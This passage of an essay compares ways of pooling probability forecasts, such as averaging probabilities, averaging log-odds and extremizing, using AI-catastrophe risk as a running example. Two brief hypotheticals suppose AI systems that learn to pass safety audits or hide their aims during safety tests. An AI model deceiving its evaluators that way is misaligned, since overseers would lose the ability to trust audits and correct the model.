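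### The humble cosmologist's revenge

If linear pooling is right, though, the humble cosmologist should take a gamble that most people would refuse. He spread his professed ignorance evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, and averaging turned it into a 1 in 230 risk of a simulation shutdown. Suppose he now has five minutes to decide whether to switch on a machine that would make the simulation's operators, if there are any, protect us for ever, but which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. That is less than a quarter of the shutdown risk, so by this reasoning he should switch it on. The same reasoning could lead someone who is 99% sure that AI risk is nonsense to bomb a data centre because of the other 1%.

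This objection is serious because the law of total probability can't be wrong. The best reply is that his prior, the spread of belief he started with, does not describe ignorance. About nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the 1% chance he gave to the risk being between 10% and 100%, and someone ignorant of the risk need not have chosen 1%.

His answer also depends on where he chose to stop. If the risk is spread evenly over k orders of magnitude below 100%, its average is about 1/(2.3k). Stopping at 10^−10 instead of 10^−100 would have given 1 in 23, and going on to 10^−1000 would have given 1 in 2,300. Averaging the log-odds makes the answer depend far more on the stopping point, giving about 10^−5 for a stop at 10^−10, 10^−50 for 10^−100 and 10^−500 for 10^−1000. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to express ignorance about a probability, has an average of 50% for a yes-or-no event.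 Nobody would accept that as the risk of a simulation shutdown either, since most of the strange things people can imagine are not true.

In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one reader gives an everyday example of the problem. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replies with a case where averaging the same numbers is much more sensible. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine treat the sequence as random and say one in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says one in ten. Equal weights give the tenth person far too much influence in the first case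 and too little in the second, and you can't tell which case you are in from the ten numbers alone.

So the reply succeeds, but it makes the choice of weights very important, and there is no agreed way to weight a hypothesis supported only by a clever argument. Assigning a 10% weight to a benign AI scenario can be as careless as the cosmologist's choice of 1%.

Some of the reluctance to use the machine may also arise because the cosmologist's estimate is fragile, and have little to do with its size. A little research could change the estimate enormously, and it is usually wise to do that research before taking an irreversible step. In the story, he has only five minutes, which is too little time to do it.

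### When the scenarios overlap or the list is incomplete

The law of total probability requires that exactly one scenario on the list is true. People's lists of AI scenarios often don't meet this requirement, because they consist of themes that can occur together. For example, "progress is rapid" and "governments regulate AI strictly" could both be true or both be false.

Suppose rapid progress has a probability of 60%, strict regulation has a probability of 50%, and the two are independent. Because they can occur together, we need to list their combinations. The risks in this table are invented.

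| Combination | Weight | Risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, weak regulation | 30% | 90% | 27 points |
| Rapid progress, strict regulation | 30% | 30% | 9 points |
| Slow progress, strict regulation | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Slow progress, weak regulation | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | | 37.2% |

Someone who kept the two original themes would put the risk at 60% under rapid progress and 18.4% under strict regulation. If she rescaled the themes' weights from 60% and 50% to sum to 100%, she would get an average of 41.1%, but she would be counting futures with both features twice and leaving out futures with neither.

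A list can also leave out the scenario that turns out to be true. Ord and colleagues describe how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. His calculation left out radioactive decay, among other things. Physicists hadn't discovered it yet, so even a careful list of the rival hypotheses of his day would have missed it.

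The formula can handle this if the list includes an entry for "something else", which has the same role as "not A" in the correction for flawed arguments. Suppose the person in the main example gives 5% of the total weight to unlisted possibilities and divides the rest between the grim and benign scenarios in the same proportions as before, so that the grim scenario has 85.5% and the benign one 9.5%. If she has no idea how dangerous the unlisted possibilities are, her overall risk estimate could be anywhere from 85.9% to 90.9%. To narrow that range, she has to estimate the risk of something she hasn't thought of, and her record of past surprises may be the best guide available.

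Sometimes the inputs reflect separate evidence about the same question rather than rival hypotheses. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who start with the same open mind about how often a coin lands heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100 tosses of the same coin. Averaging their probabilities for each possible bias gives a curve with two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and very little in between. But the 200 tosses together point to a bias near 50%, which the averaged curve treats as very unlikely. Averaging would be right if one of them had instead watched the wrong coin and nobody knew which person had.

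## When does averaging log-odds make sense?

Forecasters who share the same picture of the world can still disagree because they know different things. Advocates of averaging log-odds treat each stated probability as evidence of what the forecaster knows, and argue that averaging probabilities discards much of that information.

In Sevilla's main example, an outsider who knows little about a subject gives an event a probability of 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives it one in 1,000. Sevilla then asks how the combined estimate should change if the insider had said one in 10,000 instead.

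| Insider's probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |

An insider who started from the same prior would need evidence about ten times as strong to reach the lower figure. Yet the linear pool barely changes, because the outsider's 10% contributes five percentage points to it in both cases.

Mennen objects that the example is unfair because we know who is better informed but pool as if we didn't. He is right that the insider should get more weight, but even with 90% of the weight on her, the linear pool barely changes with her estimate, giving 1.09% in the first case and 1.009% in the second. If she knows everything the outsider knows and more, the right answer is her own figure, and both pools are too high.

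Sevilla replies that he made the extreme forecaster an insider only for illustration, and that the example works just as well with two equally knowledgeable forecasters. This stronger claim requires extreme forecasts to carry more information in general, even when we don't know who the insider is.

### Why a confident forecast might deserve more influence

Bayes' rule updates log-odds by adding a term for the evidence. If evidence is ten times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't, it adds 2.3 (the natural log of 10), whatever probability the forecaster started from. If everyone started from the same probability, how far each person's log-odds have moved measures the strength of her evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, therefore interpret logarithmic pooling, which averages log-odds, as averaging the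 experts' evidence.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives the example of two forecasters, one who says 0.1% and one who says 50%. It argues that the first, if she is calibrated, must have very strong evidence against the event, while the second has no evidence either way. Averaging the log-odds, which gives about 3%, therefore seems more sensible than averaging the probabilities, which gives 25%.

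Averaging log-odds depends heavily on forecasters being well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of e^−100, another gives it 50%, and it happens. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the event a probability of about e^−50, for a log score of 50 (lower is better), while the forecaster who said 50% scores 0.69. It would take about 72 forecasts of 50% to add up to the pool's score on this one event. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* allows for imperfect calibration, provided that no forecaster understates a probability by more than a constant factor. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 99.9% could be understating the chance of avoiding it, which she puts at 0.1%, and she has no record of similar forecasts that could show whether that figure is too low by a factor of two or two hundred.

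### Forecasters who watch the same process

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation in which extreme forecasts deserve more influence. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up and down as information arrives, and its current value is always the best estimate of its later ones. At the end, the computer draws the outcome using the final probability. Each forecaster sees the probability at one random moment and reports it. Neither the forecasters nor the person pooling their reports knows when each forecaster looked.

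All the forecasters are calibrated, but those who observed the process later know more. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew when the process was more volatile. This is because a process starting at 50% tends to move towards 0% or 100%, so the more extreme of two forecasts is usually the later, better-informed one.

In a version with only two stages, the probability starts at 50% and later jumps to either 1% or 99%. If one forecaster says 50% and the other says 1%, the second must have made their forecast after the jump, so the right answer is 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 9.1%, which is closer but still well off.

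Mennen had written in his post that averaging log-odds was never correct. He first objected that the simulated forecasters were overconfident, but withdrew this once he understood the set-up, and agreed that averaging log-odds did better in the simulation for good reasons. The simulation's author had expected the result before running it, and noted that one can always invent a toy example that favors a particular method.

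Another reader suggested that each forecaster's log-odds might be the correct log-odds plus a random error, perhaps from a few false clues. Suppose the correct probability is 99% and the errors are equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by nine. Half the forecasters then say 91.7% and half say 99.9%. Averaging their log-odds recovers 99%, while averaging their probabilities gives 95.8%. Mennen replied that even a single forecast of this kind needs adjusting for its error, so averaging log-odds can't be the exact answer for a small group. The reader accepted this but thought that with many forecasters the average log-odds would still converge on the truth, as the median would.

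### When the milder forecast carries more information

The result depends on the simulation starting at 50%. Suppose instead that the probability starts at 0.1%, and that later information raises it to 50% in one case out of 500 and lowers it to zero in the rest. In the rare case, a forecaster who looked early says 0.1% and one who looks late says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the right answer is now 50%. The linear pool (25%) is closer to that than the logarithmic pool (3%).

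Neyman and Roughgarden used these same two forecasts to show why averaging log-odds makes sense. Their reading assumes that people start at 50% before they have any evidence. But a calibrated forecaster who says 0.1% may know only that such events are rare.

Mennen's own counterexample is about the next 20 flips of a coin. One expert treats every possible string of heads and tails as equally likely, so each gets a probability of one in 1,048,576. The other gives 10% to one particular string, 00100010101111010000, and divides the rest evenly among the others. The first expert's probability for that string is far more extreme, but anyone would give it for an ordinary coin. The second expert is claiming to know something remarkable, and Mennen thinks the expert wouldn't do so without a good reason. The linear pool gives the string 5%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about one in 3,100.

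An extreme probability therefore indicates strong evidence only when it is far from the forecaster's starting probability. People disagree about the starting probability for AI catastrophe. Someone who starts from the rarity of human extinction would need an enormous amount of evidence to justify 99.9%. Someone who thinks that machines much smarter than people would kill us by default may need hardly any further evidence for that figure, but would need some to justify going as low as 5%.

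*Robust forecast aggregation* studies how to combine forecasts without knowing how the forecasters got their evidence. Some rules do reasonably well for two forecasters when one knows everything the other knows and more, as in the simulation. But when many forecasters have independent evidence of the same kind, no rule does better in the limit than ignoring them and answering 50%, by the paper's measure of regret. So any useful rule for a large group must use some knowledge of how the forecasts arose.

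### Pooling before or after an update

Advocates of averaging log-odds also appeal to external Bayesianity, the property that pooling gives the same result whether it happens before or after everyone updates on the same new fact. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, credits Albert Madansky with first studying this property, in 1964. In his RAND Corporation memorandum *Externally Bayesian Groups*, Madansky proposed that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

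The proof for two forecasters takes one line. Let their odds be o₁ and o₂, with weights w and 1 − w, and let the new fact be k times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by k, so

(k × o₁)^w × (k × o₂)^(1 − w) = k × o₁^w × o₂^(1 − w)

The left side is the result of updating and then pooling, and the right side is the result of pooling and then updating. The factor k factors out with an exponent of one because the weights sum to one. Extremizing breaks this property because it makes the exponents sum to more than one.

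Linear pooling with fixed weights fails the test, sometimes by a wide margin. The table uses equal weights.

| Forecasts and new evidence | Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50%, evidence 3 to 1 in favour | Linear | 56.3% | 50% |
| | Logarithmic | 50% | 50% |
| 50% and 99.9%, evidence 100 to 1 against | Linear | 2.9% | 45.9% |
| | Logarithmic | 24% | 24% |

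In the second case, a group that averages probabilities could end up at 2.9% or 45.9% depending only on when it met. Allard and colleagues reviewed ways of combining sources such as geophysics and remote sensing, and Sevilla cites them as favouring logarithmic pooling mainly because it avoids this dependence on timing.

The proof that averaging log-odds is the only externally Bayesian method depends on conditions that writers often omit. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, considers people who each have a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. They must share a likelihood, meaning they agree on how probable the new data would be for each possible value. Given that, and "certain regularity conditions" on the pooling formula, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights summing to one is the only externally Bayesian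 formula. Two years later, Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described every externally Bayesian formula and gave conditions under which the result reduces to a geometric average.

Without such conditions, external Bayesianity is no reason to prefer an average of log-odds to a median. If three forecasters on a yes-or-no question all multiply their odds by the same factor, the one in the middle stays in the middle, so taking the median before or after the update gives the same answer. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that logarithmic pooling isn't the only externally Bayesian method that respects unanimous opinions, though they consider it the most natural.

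### Should new evidence change the weights?

Mennen thinks external Bayesianity is a defect in a rule that treats forecasters equally. Some forecasters expect a given piece of evidence more than others do, so when it arrives, we learn about the forecasters as well as the event. A rule that keeps their weights equal ignores that information.

His point explains why the linear rule fails in the first case in the table. Suppose the new fact had a 60% chance of turning up if the event will happen and a 20% chance if it won't. The forecaster at 10% then gave the fact a 24% chance of turning up (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%), and the one at 50% gave it a 40% chance. If we treat the weights as probabilities that each forecaster is the one to trust, Bayes' rule moves them from 50% each to 37.5% and 62.5%. The forecasters' updated probabilities are 25% and 75%, and their average with the new weights is 56.3%,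 the same as pooling first gave. So linear pooling passes the test once the weights are updated on the evidence. The logarithmic pool now fails it, because it gives 56.8% with the new weights instead of the 50% that pooling first gave.

Sevilla doubts that the weights should change, because pooling brings no new evidence about the experts. Who is right depends on what the weights mean. If they express how likely each forecaster is to have the correct model, they must respond to evidence, as Mennen requires. But suppose the forecasters hold different clues about a single event, and the new fact is independent of those clues once we know whether the event happens. Then the new fact multiplies the odds based on all the clues by k, however much the forecasters disagree. We don't need to reassess the forecasters, and a logarithmic pool with fixed weights responds correctly.

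### Scenarios that disagree about the evidence

Genest's requirement of a common likelihood is hard to meet for scenarios of advanced AI, because rival scenarios typically differ in what an observation implies as well as in how likely catastrophe is.

Suppose AI systems pass a year of strict safety audits. In the benign scenario, audits can detect dangerous systems, so a clean record is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. In the grim scenario, dangerous systems have learned to pass audits, so a clean record is equally likely either way. As in the earlier case, the grim scenario starts with a 99.9% risk and 90% of the weight, and the benign one with a 5% risk. Before the audits, the logarithmic pool gives odds of about 373 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. Updating each scenario on the clean record and then pooling with the same weights lowers the odds to about 318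 to 1.

Someone who pools the odds before updating on the audits has no agreed factor to multiply them by. The grim scenario's factor would leave the pooled odds at 373, and the benign scenario's would cut them to about 75. She can get 318 only by also pooling the factors, using a weighted geometric mean, which comes to about 0.85. External Bayesianity does not justify this further choice about how to combine opinions, because it covers only evidence whose force everyone agrees on.

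Human forecasters can disagree in the same way. Someone who expects AI systems to deceive their makers and someone who doesn't will interpret the same clean audit differently. In that case, external Bayesianity is no argument for averaging their log-odds either.

### When each forecaster has separate evidence

External Bayesianity is about evidence that everyone learns. Pettigrew and Weisberg examine what happens when people gather evidence separately and share only their conclusions.

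Baccelli and Stewart published an argument for geometric pooling in 2023. Suppose you and a colleague start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin: one third each for two heads and two tails, and one sixth each for the two mixed sequences. You see the first toss land heads. Your colleague sees the second land tails. Together you know that the sequence was heads then tails. Geometric pooling of your updated probabilities gives that sequence 100%, because it is the only one that neither of you has ruled out. Linear pooling gives one third each to heads then tails, two heads, and two tails.

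Pettigrew and Weisberg object that other rules, such as one based on the harmonic mean, work equally well here. They also object that if you and your colleague started with different probabilities, geometric pooling mixes in your colleague's starting point along with the evidence, which you may not want. Finally, they argue that a colleague who tells you the probability of every sequence has usually revealed which sequences the evidence excludes, so you could update on the evidence yourself instead of pooling.

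More realistically, people share their beliefs about how biased the coin is. In the earlier case of 70 heads in one person's 100 tosses and 30 in another's, geometric pooling of those beliefs amounts to updating on 50 heads in 100 tosses. The result has the right centre but uses only half the data, or a fiftieth with 50 people. Multiplying the beliefs without taking the square root, which Dietrich and List call multiplicative pooling, uses all the data. But if the same people pool again later, their old tosses count twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg give a case in which two people have seen one head in four tosses between them, but after two rounds of multiplicative pooling their beliefs are as if they had seen two heads in six.

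They also prove a result that complicates the case for log-odds. Suppose both people have seen the same number of tosses and started with the same belief about the bias, from a standard family that includes treating every bias as equally likely. Then pooling their beliefs about the bias geometrically gives the next toss a probability equal to the ordinary average of their two predictions.

For example, suppose one person sees 10 heads in 100 tosses of a bent coin and another sees none in a different 100 tosses of it. If both began by treating every bias as equally likely, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 10.8% and 1%. Someone with the same starting assumption who had seen all 200 tosses would say 5.4%.

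| Method | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| Updating on all 200 tosses | 5.4% |
| Averaging the two probabilities | 5.9% |
| Pooling beliefs about the bias geometrically | 5.9% |
| Averaging the log-odds of the two predictions | 3.3% |

Averaging probabilities still comes closer to the right estimate here, even though the two people aren't describing competing scenarios, because the person who says 1% has seen no more tosses than the person who says 10.8%. An estimate of AI risk based on how often past technologies caused disasters is more like a count of tosses than an insider's tip.

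### Each scoring rule has its own pool

A final argument for log-odds starts from how we score forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule, which for the Brier score is linear pooling and for the log score is logarithmic pooling. (With more than two outcomes the proof needs a technical condition, but both of these scores meet it.)

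If you know nothing about a question but can consult forecasters who do, you could choose one at random, with chances equal to the weights, and copy that person's answer. The matching pool gives you the largest guaranteed improvement over the average score from choosing at random, and that improvement is the same for every outcome.

Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 50%. If you copy one at random, your average Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't, and your average log score is 1.498 or 0.399. The table shows how much lower these penalties would be if you gave a single answer instead.

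| Your answer | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (logarithmic pool) | −0.033 | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 30% (linear pool) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 35% | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.448 | −0.032 |

Suppose two forecasts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 30%, and averaging the log-odds gives 25%. Under the Brier score, 30% improves on the expected score from choosing one of the two forecasts at random by 0.04, whether or not the event happens, while 25% does worse than choosing at random if the event happens. Under the log score, both averages improve on choosing at random in either case, 25% by 0.112 and 30% by at least 0.043.

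This follows from the difference between the penalty for an answer P if the event happens and the penalty if it doesn't. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − P)² − P² = 1 − 2P. For the log score, it is ln((1 − P)/P), which is minus the log-odds. Raising P helps if the event happens and hurts if it doesn't, so the smaller of the two improvements is largest when they are equal. This happens when the difference for your answer equals the forecasters' average difference. For the Brier score, that means averaging probabilities, and for the log score, it means averaging log-odds.

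Neyman thinks the judgment behind a choice of score should also guide the choice of pooling rule. He does not conclude that people should choose a rule to suit whichever score someone else will apply. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has a reason to use the log score and average log-odds, while someone who would round both to zero has a reason to use the Brier score and average probabilities.

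The guarantee compares the pool only with a forecaster chosen at random, and it holds even if all the forecasters are badly informed. In the coin-string example, each pool's guarantee holds under its own score whether the second expert has inside knowledge or made up the string.

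## When is a pooled probability too timid or too bold?

A pooled forecast can be miscalibrated even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and each of two forecasters gets a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signals' errors are independent. Each forecaster says 80% or 20%, depending on her signal. The table shows the results for 1,000 such events.

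| Forecasts | Occasions | Event happens | Frequency | Either average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 340 | 320 | 94.1% | 80% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 320 | 160 | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 20% |

Each favourable signal multiplies the odds by 4, so two of them raise the odds from 1 to 16, a probability of 94.1%. Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds both give 80%, because no average can be higher than its highest input. With five such forecasters, the right answer would be 99.9%, but both averages would still be 80%.

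Averaging the two forecasts still helps here, lowering the mean Brier score from 0.16 for each forecaster alone to 0.131. Someone who gave the frequencies in the table would score 0.118.

### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of forecasts, never gives a calibrated result when the individual forecasts are calibrated but sometimes differ. This holds whenever at least two of the forecasts have nonzero weight.

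The case of two forecasters needs only a little algebra. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for the average over many occasions. If a forecaster is calibrated, then Y averages p on the occasions when she says p, so E[Yp₁] = E[p₁²], and likewise for p₂. For the pool P = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, this gives

E[YP] = wE[p₁²] + (1 − w)E[p₂²]

E[P²] = wE[p₁²] + (1 − w)E[p₂²] − w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

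If the pool were calibrated, these would be equal. But the first is larger by w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²], which is zero only if the forecasters always agree or one of them has all the weight. The pool has the right average, so a positive gap means the event tends to happen more often than the pool implies when the pool is high, and less often when it is low.

The size of the gap depends on how much the forecasters disagree across all occasions. In the example, they differ by 60 points on 32% of occasions, which makes the gap 0.0288. That is 47% of the pool's variance of 0.0612, so the pool should be 47% farther from the base rate. A pool of 80%, which is 30 points above the 50% base rate, should move to 44 points above it, or 94%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) likewise warns that linear pools become more underconfident as a crowd becomes more diverse, and proposes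 discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

When two people who disagreed last week both say 80% today, their pooled probability needs a correction. Their past disagreements show that they have different information, which makes their agreement today stronger evidence.

The proof covers only averages of probabilities. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) say in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that averages of log-odds are also underconfident, as they are in the example.

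Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the probabilities and then apply the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes, and setting both to the same number above 1 pushes it away from 50%. With both at 3, 80% becomes 94.2%, almost exactly what the example requires. Weather forecasters still use this method, though *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes it as less common than plain linear pooling. The parameters have to be estimated from past forecasts with known outcomes.

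### Extremizing and the reasons for it

Extremizing is a simpler correction. It multiplies the pooled log-odds L by a factor a greater than one:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−aL))

Multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor a is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power a. A pool of 80% has odds of 4, so a factor of 1.5 gives odds of 8, or 88.9%, and a factor of 2 gives odds of 16, or 94.1%. With n forecasters whose errors are independent and a prior of 50%, the right factor is n.

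Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014. One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors in forecasts near either end pull their average towards the middle. Averaging log-odds largely avoids this. The other is that each forecaster knows she may lack information that others have, so she sensibly stays closer to 50%. The group has more information than its typical member, so it should be more confident. This second problem affects averages of log-odds as well.

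Also in 2014, Satopää and other colleagues derived the formula by assuming that each forecaster is underconfident. In the paper on information diversity, Satopää and colleagues instead assume that forecasters are calibrated but have different information. They criticise earlier work for choosing an average first and then correcting it with a factor that happens to fit the data.

A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is two-thirds. If they saw different flips, it is four-fifths. Nobody can tell which answer is right from the two forecasts alone.

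Their model treats the information about an event as many small pieces, some for it and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see a fifth of the pieces and both say 80%. The right pooled probability is 80% if they see the same fifth, about 88% if half of what each sees is shared, and about 97% if they share nothing. If they instead see different halves, they have all the information between them, and two forecasts of 80% make the event certain.

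### Which starting point to move away from

Multiplying log-odds moves a probability away from 50%, which makes sense if the forecasters started at 50%. If they started elsewhere, the evidence they have is whatever moved them from that starting point. With a starting log-odds of L₀, the corrected formula is

L₀ + a(L − L₀)

The next table shows how much this matters when two forecasters both say 80%. "Separate" means their evidence is independent once we know whether the event happens.

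| Both started at | Their evidence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Separate | 98.5% |
| 50% | Separate | 94.1% |
| 90% | Separate | 64% |
| Any of these | The same | 80% |

In the third row, each forecaster has found evidence against the event and come down from 90% to 80%. Together they have twice as much evidence against it, so the pooled probability should be lower than either forecast. Moving a pooled probability towards 50% is called antiextremizing. Casey Lichtendahl and colleagues analysed a model in which forecasters share some information and each also has a private sample. They found that the best rule doesn't always extremize the average.

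The starting point matters just as much for rare events. If two forecasters both start at 10% and separate evidence moves each of them to 30%, the right combined estimate is 62%. Extremizing their average away from 50% by a factor of 2 gives about 16%, which is further from 62% than the unadjusted 30%. So anyone who wants to extremize estimates of AI catastrophe must first settle the starting probability, which is disputed.

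### How far to push when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that works reasonably well however much the experts' information overlaps. Their main assumption is that the experts' information is substitutable, which roughly means that each extra piece is worth less the more you already know.

Their rule averages the forecasts and moves the result away from the prior by a factor d, which depends on the number of experts k:

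d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

This factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It multiplies the average's distance from the prior in probability, not in log-odds. In the opening example, the prior is 50% and the average is 80%, so the rule gives 50 + 1.29 × 30, or about 89%. That falls between the 80% that would be right if both forecasters had seen the same signal and the 94% that would be right if their signals were independent.

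They measure performance by how much a method reduces the expected squared error compared with just stating the prior. Someone who knew everything the experts knew would achieve the largest possible reduction. The table shows what share of that reduction each method achieves in the worst case.

| Experts | Trust one at random | Average | Average and extremize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
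| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

Neyman and Roughgarden show that without knowing the prior, no method can guarantee much more accuracy than a plain average does. A poor guess at the prior could therefore reduce accuracy by more than extremizing improves it.

The theorem applies to estimates of any quantity, so the rule can give impossible probabilities. Two forecasts of 90% with a prior of 50% would give about 102%. Sevilla avoids this by applying the same factor to log-odds, which turns 90% into 94.5%, but the theorem doesn't cover that use. Neyman thinks people should choose the factor from data where they can, and expects they should extremize less when the forecasts are close together, since the experts then probably share more information.

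### When two reports of 50% mean 100%

Ord gives an example in which no average of the forecasts is right. Someone shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and deals one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately tell you the chance that C will win. Both say 50%, so any average is also 50%. But A can't have the King, since A would then have said 0%, and neither can B. So C has the King and is certain to win.

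Both averages give 50%, so extremizing away from 50% changes nothing. Extremizing away from the prior of one-third moves the estimate in the right direction, but the recommended factor for two experts raises it only to 55%.

The example violates Neyman and Roughgarden's assumption because each report makes the other more valuable. Before anyone reports, the expected squared error is 4/18. Learning what A knows reduces it by 1/18, to 3/18. Also learning what B knows removes the remaining 3/18, three times the first reduction.

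The "weak substitutes" condition excludes such cases. It requires that learning an expert's information never reduces the expected squared error more when you already know what other experts know than when you don't. Neyman and Roughgarden found this condition too weak, because in some contrived cases that meet it, no rule can guarantee better results than trusting a random expert. Their results use a stronger condition, "projective substitutes", which requires that telling two groups of experts one more expert's information never makes it harder for one group to predict what the other believes.

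Sevilla thinks the dependence between the card players is unusual, and points out that the example no longer works if C also reports a probability. C can see the King and says 100%, which raises the logarithmic pool to 100% but the linear pool to only 67%.

Specialists in AI could easily be in the position of A and B. One might know that a new system can hide its aims during safety tests, and another that its developers will release anything that passes those tests. Each fact alone might justify only moderate concern, but an average of two moderate estimates would understate the risk that the facts imply together. The specialists can avoid this by exchanging their reasons before they state a number.

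### When the forecasters are too sure of themselves

So far the forecasters have been calibrated. Suppose instead that the two in the opening example get the same signals but overstate them, saying 95% or 5%. When both say 95%, the event still happens 94.1% of the time. Their average, 95%, is almost right because their overconfidence makes up for the evidence that averaging leaves out. Extremizing by a factor of 2 would give 99.7%, which worsens the average log score on those occasions from 0.22 to 0.35.

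The choice between the two averages also matters when overconfident forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster says 99.9%, but events she gives that probability happen only 80% of the time. A second forecaster has no evidence and says 50%, the prior, so the right pooled probability is 80%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 75% |
| Average the log-odds | 96.9% |
| Average the log-odds and extremize by 1.5 | 99.4% |

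The linear pool is slightly too low, and the others are much too high. Linear pooling does well here because it pulls the estimate towards the middle, which also makes it underconfident when forecasters are calibrated.

In 2004 Stephen Hora examined the same effect in forecasts of quantities, where each expert gives a whole distribution instead of one probability. *Combining Predictive Distributions* describes a general tendency for linear pooling to increase dispersion. Suppose one expert expects something to happen in 2035 and another in 2041, each with a standard deviation of two years. The linear pool is centred on 2038 with a standard deviation of 3.6 years, because it includes the experts' disagreement as well as their stated uncertainty. That is too wide if the experts are calibrated, but it may be about right if they have understated their uncertainty.

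This protection works only when people disagree. If two people both say 99.9% because they believe the same flawed argument, averaging their probabilities and averaging their log-odds both give 99.9%. If such claims come true 80% of the time, multiplying the log-odds by about 0.2 corrects the estimate. Estimating that factor requires a record of similar claims, and there is no such record for human extinction.

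### Why a mixture of scenarios needs no such correction

The person in the main example gave 90% weight to a grim scenario with 99.9% risk and 10% weight to a benign one with 5% risk, for a linear pool of 90.4%. Under Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, linear pools of calibrated forecasts are always underconfident. If the theorem applies to her scenarios, perhaps she should raise her estimate. Extremizing it by a factor of 1.5 would give 96.7%.

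But the theorem is about calibrated forecasts of the same event, and her two inputs aren't calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster says 99.9%, the event happens 99.9% of the time, but her 99.9% only has to hold when the grim scenario is true. Someone who said 99.9% whichever scenario was true would be overconfident, because the event would happen only 90.4% of the time. Someone who always said 5% would be estimating too low.

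The reason for extremizing is also missing when one person combines scenarios. In the opening example, each forecaster's 80% left out the other's signal, and averaging didn't restore it. Satopää and colleagues assume that their forecasters share one model of the world and differ only in what information they use. Here one person holds both conditional risks and both weights, and the weights already include her evidence about which scenario is true. If the weights and the conditional risks are right, the mixture is right by the law of total probability, and extremizing it can only introduce an error.

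Statistics has different names for the two tasks, although writers often mix them up. Wang and colleagues use "model averaging" for methods that allow for uncertainty about the model, and "forecast combination" for combining forecasts into a better one. Those forecasts may themselves come from model averaging. If ten people each work out a mixture over their own scenarios and someone then pools the ten totals, the theorem applies to that last step, provided the totals are calibrated.

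A mixture can still be badly calibrated if its inputs are wrong, but the remedy is to change the inputs. Suppose the person had given the grim scenario 99% instead of 90%, and hypotheses that people give 99% turn out to be true only 90% of the time. Her mixture would be 98.95% when it should be 90.4%. Correcting the weight would fix this, whereas extremizing would move the mixture even farther from 90.4%.

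## Which rule has done better on questions with known answers?

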